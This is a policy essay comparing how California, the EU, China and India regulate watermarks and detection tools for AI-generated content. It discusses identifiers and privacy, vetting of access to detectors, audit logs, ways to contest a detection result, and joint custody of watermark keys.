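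SB 1000 bars the public tool from showing personal information unless the person concerned has expressly consented to including it. Before consenting, the user must receive a notice that the information becomes part of the file's "permanent digital footprint" and that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation. Such a notice would have warned the filmmaker whose editing software put her name on an undercover clip. But the display rule binds only the AI provider's tool, so an independent program that reads Content Credentials could still display the name.

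The 2024 act also barred the tool from showing unique device or system information that could point to a particular user. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the bill, lists the definition of this information among those the bill removed. The law now uses the definition of "personal information" in California's general privacy law, which covers many unique identifiers, so the protection may have changed little.

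The hidden disclosure must contain a "unique identifier", which the act does not define. A provider could generate a random number for each picture and keep no record of who requested it, or it could store the number with the user's account, which would let anyone with access to its records trace the picture to that user. California's rules on what the detection tool shows and what the provider learns through it do not stop the provider from keeping such records.

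The chairs of the EU working group on marking called the California and EU rules "aligned" in a California State Senate press release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The rules are compatible on user identity only if the provider is careful about what the mark contains. The EU code requires detection results to include any additional information in the mark, so a company that put California's identifier in its pictures worldwide would have to show it in its European detector. A random number with no link to an account would satisfy both laws without identifying the user.

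SB 1000 creates a new privacy problem for disabled people. It delays the whole law until January 1, 2029 for AI systems that function primarily as assistive technology. From that date, the hidden disclosure must include whether the system is primarily assistive technology. A picture or voice recording from such a system would carry no name, but anyone who checked it with the free detection tool could infer that the person who made it probably has a disability. The EU avoids this by exempting much of the same output from marking.

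### Content numbers in China and India

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible labels on much AI-made content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a content number, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label.

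A provider may give a user a version without the visible label on request if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the file. Requesting unlabelled content therefore leaves a more certain record than accepting the label. The EU code has no equivalent rule and disclaims any general duty to log prompts or user interactions.

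The content number contains no name, but Chinese rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify their users' real identities. A provider that stores the number with the account can therefore supply a name. In a February 2026 article, Yu Yonghe, who heads a technology bureau at China's internet regulator, presented traceability as an aim of the system. According to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, he said labelling makes it possible to trace, among other things, who generated the content. Under the EU's guidelines, identifying who generated the content is not part of marking.

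India amended its rules for internet intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people make synthetic audio or video must label it and, as far as is technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The identifier must point to the computer system that produced the content, so it need not identify a person. Services may not let users remove the label or the metadata.

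The Indian rules also require services to warn users that, if they break the law with synthetic content, the service may identify them to the victim in accordance with applicable law. The service would identify them from its account records, so the identifier, like the watermark in the mayor's case, would show which company to ask. The ban on removal also means that people with something to fear from the metadata, such as dissidents, could not lawfully get a copy without it from an Indian service.

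### Who vets the checkers

The EU code requires providers to verify the experts who use a text detector but does not specify how. Anthropic takes requests through an online form and has not published its criteria for approving them. It already admits some business customers, who are not on the code's list of experts, and plans to widen access over time. Google opens its detector for pictures, video and audio to everyone but bars bulk queries.

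The provider has little incentive to vet applicants well. If it refuses a regulator, it risks trouble, and if it approves a careless applicant, the harm falls on others. It may also struggle to judge whether a fact-checking group in a distant country is independent of its government.

EU law already has a better procedure for one group on the list: trusted flaggers, the organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority from online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, a national regulator grants this status after checking an organisation's expertise and its independence from platforms, and can withdraw it. Trusted flaggers must also publish annual reports. Regulators could extend this model to newspapers, universities and civil society groups that want text detectors, although a newspaper may not want a state body to decide whether it qualifies.

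Neither the code nor Anthropic's support page sets an expiry date for an organisation's access. Without one, a university that received access for a single research project could still use it years later in disciplinary cases. Approval could instead cover only a named purpose and lapse after a year unless the organisation applied again.

### Logs and audits

A detector's logs can protect the people whose writing it tests, because an auditor can use them to find out whether a police force has been testing a journalist's articles. But the logs also endanger a newspaper that tests a leaked memo. The code mostly protects the newspaper by requiring immediate deletion of the content, with limited traffic logs to prevent abuse. It does not require anyone to audit those logs.

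The provider could record which organisation made each check, when, for what stated purpose and with what result, without keeping the text. EU data protection law for policing already requires similar records, which must show when and why an officer consulted a police database. An auditor could use the provider's records to see, for example, whether a police force had run 40,000 checks in a week under a single case number.

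Random sampling would probably catch only persistent misuse. Suppose an auditor reviews 1% of the checks made by approved organisations. If an officer misused the detector five times, the auditor would have a 95% chance of missing all five checks. If the officer misused it 100 times, the auditor would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. Auditors would therefore also need to look for unusual volumes of checks and hear from people harmed by a result.

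People whose writing is tested often do not know it. The code does not require the checker to tell them. Police investigating a crime would have good reason to keep the test secret, but a university has no such reason. Providers could give organisations access only if they agree to notify any named person they use a result against.

### Contesting a result

The code gives accused people one useful tool. A detection service must let its users download a signed result containing a hash of the text, the time of the check and an identifier for the detector. If a university gave that file to a student, she could confirm that the university had tested her actual essay and that nobody had altered the result.

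However, only the organisation that ran the check can download the signed result, and the code does not require it to share the file. The result also does not have to include the score or the false positive rate for texts as long as the one checked. Companies must measure their error rates on texts of varied length and content, but the code does not require them to publish the figures.

Under EU data protection law, the student can also ask the university for the personal data it holds about her, which should include the detector's result. If software alone made a decision that seriously affected her, she can usually contest it and demand that a person review it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. A detector score might count too if a university relied heavily on it, though no court appears to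 have ruled on this.

The student's most useful right would be to have the detector rerun on her other work. Suppose she supplies 20 essays that she wrote before Claude's text carried any watermark, and the detector, which has a false positive rate of 1%, flags five of them. If errors are independent, the chance of at least five false positives would be about one in 730,000. A bad key would be the likely explanation, and the university should then disregard the original result.

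A provider could also let people test a limited number of their own texts if they show that they have been accused on the basis of its watermark. The limit would keep this from helping forgers, who need hundreds of queries.

### An independent or joint key holder

All these safeguards leave the key with the provider, and none of the four legal systems appears to require anyone else to hold it. The EU code comes closest by requiring a company that stops offering its detector without a replacement, for instance because it is closing, to hand the detector to the national authorities that enforce the AI Act so they can still check old content.

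An independent organisation could hold the key from the start and run the detector for the public. Srinivasan's proposed register of watermarks could grow into one. The fraud victim with the fake prospectus would then get her answer from a body with no stake in the case. The organisation could also confirm that all accounts share one key, although it could not rule out a second key that the provider had hidden from it. However, an employee could use the key to forge marked text.

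Joint custody would reduce that risk by splitting the key so that no holder can use it alone. The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in the equation of a line. Suppose the key is 7. The software picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 7 + 5x. It gives each of three holders one point on the line: 12 at x = 1, 17 at x = 2 and 22 at x = 3. Any two holders can combine their points to work out the line and find the key, 7, at x = 0. One holder alone can't do this, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, so that one point reveals nothing about the key.

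Rebuilding the whole key for every check would expose it each time. VOW's arithmetic suggests a way to avoid this, though Luan and colleagues did not propose it. If the secret key k is the sum of two numbers, k₁ and k₂, each held by a different organisation, the newspaper sends its disguised input z to both. One returns z^(k₁) and the other z^(k₂). The newspaper multiplies the two answers and gets

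z^(k₁) × z^(k₂) = z^(k₁ + k₂) = z^k

This is the value a single key holder would have returned. Neither organisation learns the other's number, and either can refuse to take part in a mass scan. Either can also block a legitimate check, so a working system would need spare holders.

Neither arrangement can stop the provider from running the detector while a key is in use, because the software that writes the mark needs the whole key for every word. But a provider could change its key each month, split the retired key among the holders and delete its own copy. After that, nobody could test last year's texts without the agreement of at least two organisations. Outsiders would still have to trust that the provider had deleted its copy.

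In 1993 the US government proposed joint custody of the keys to its Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls. Two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen. Critics objected that both agencies answered to the same government. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the part of the system that gave investigators access, and the plan failed. Holders of a watermark key would offer more protection if they were in different countries, because no single government could compel them all.
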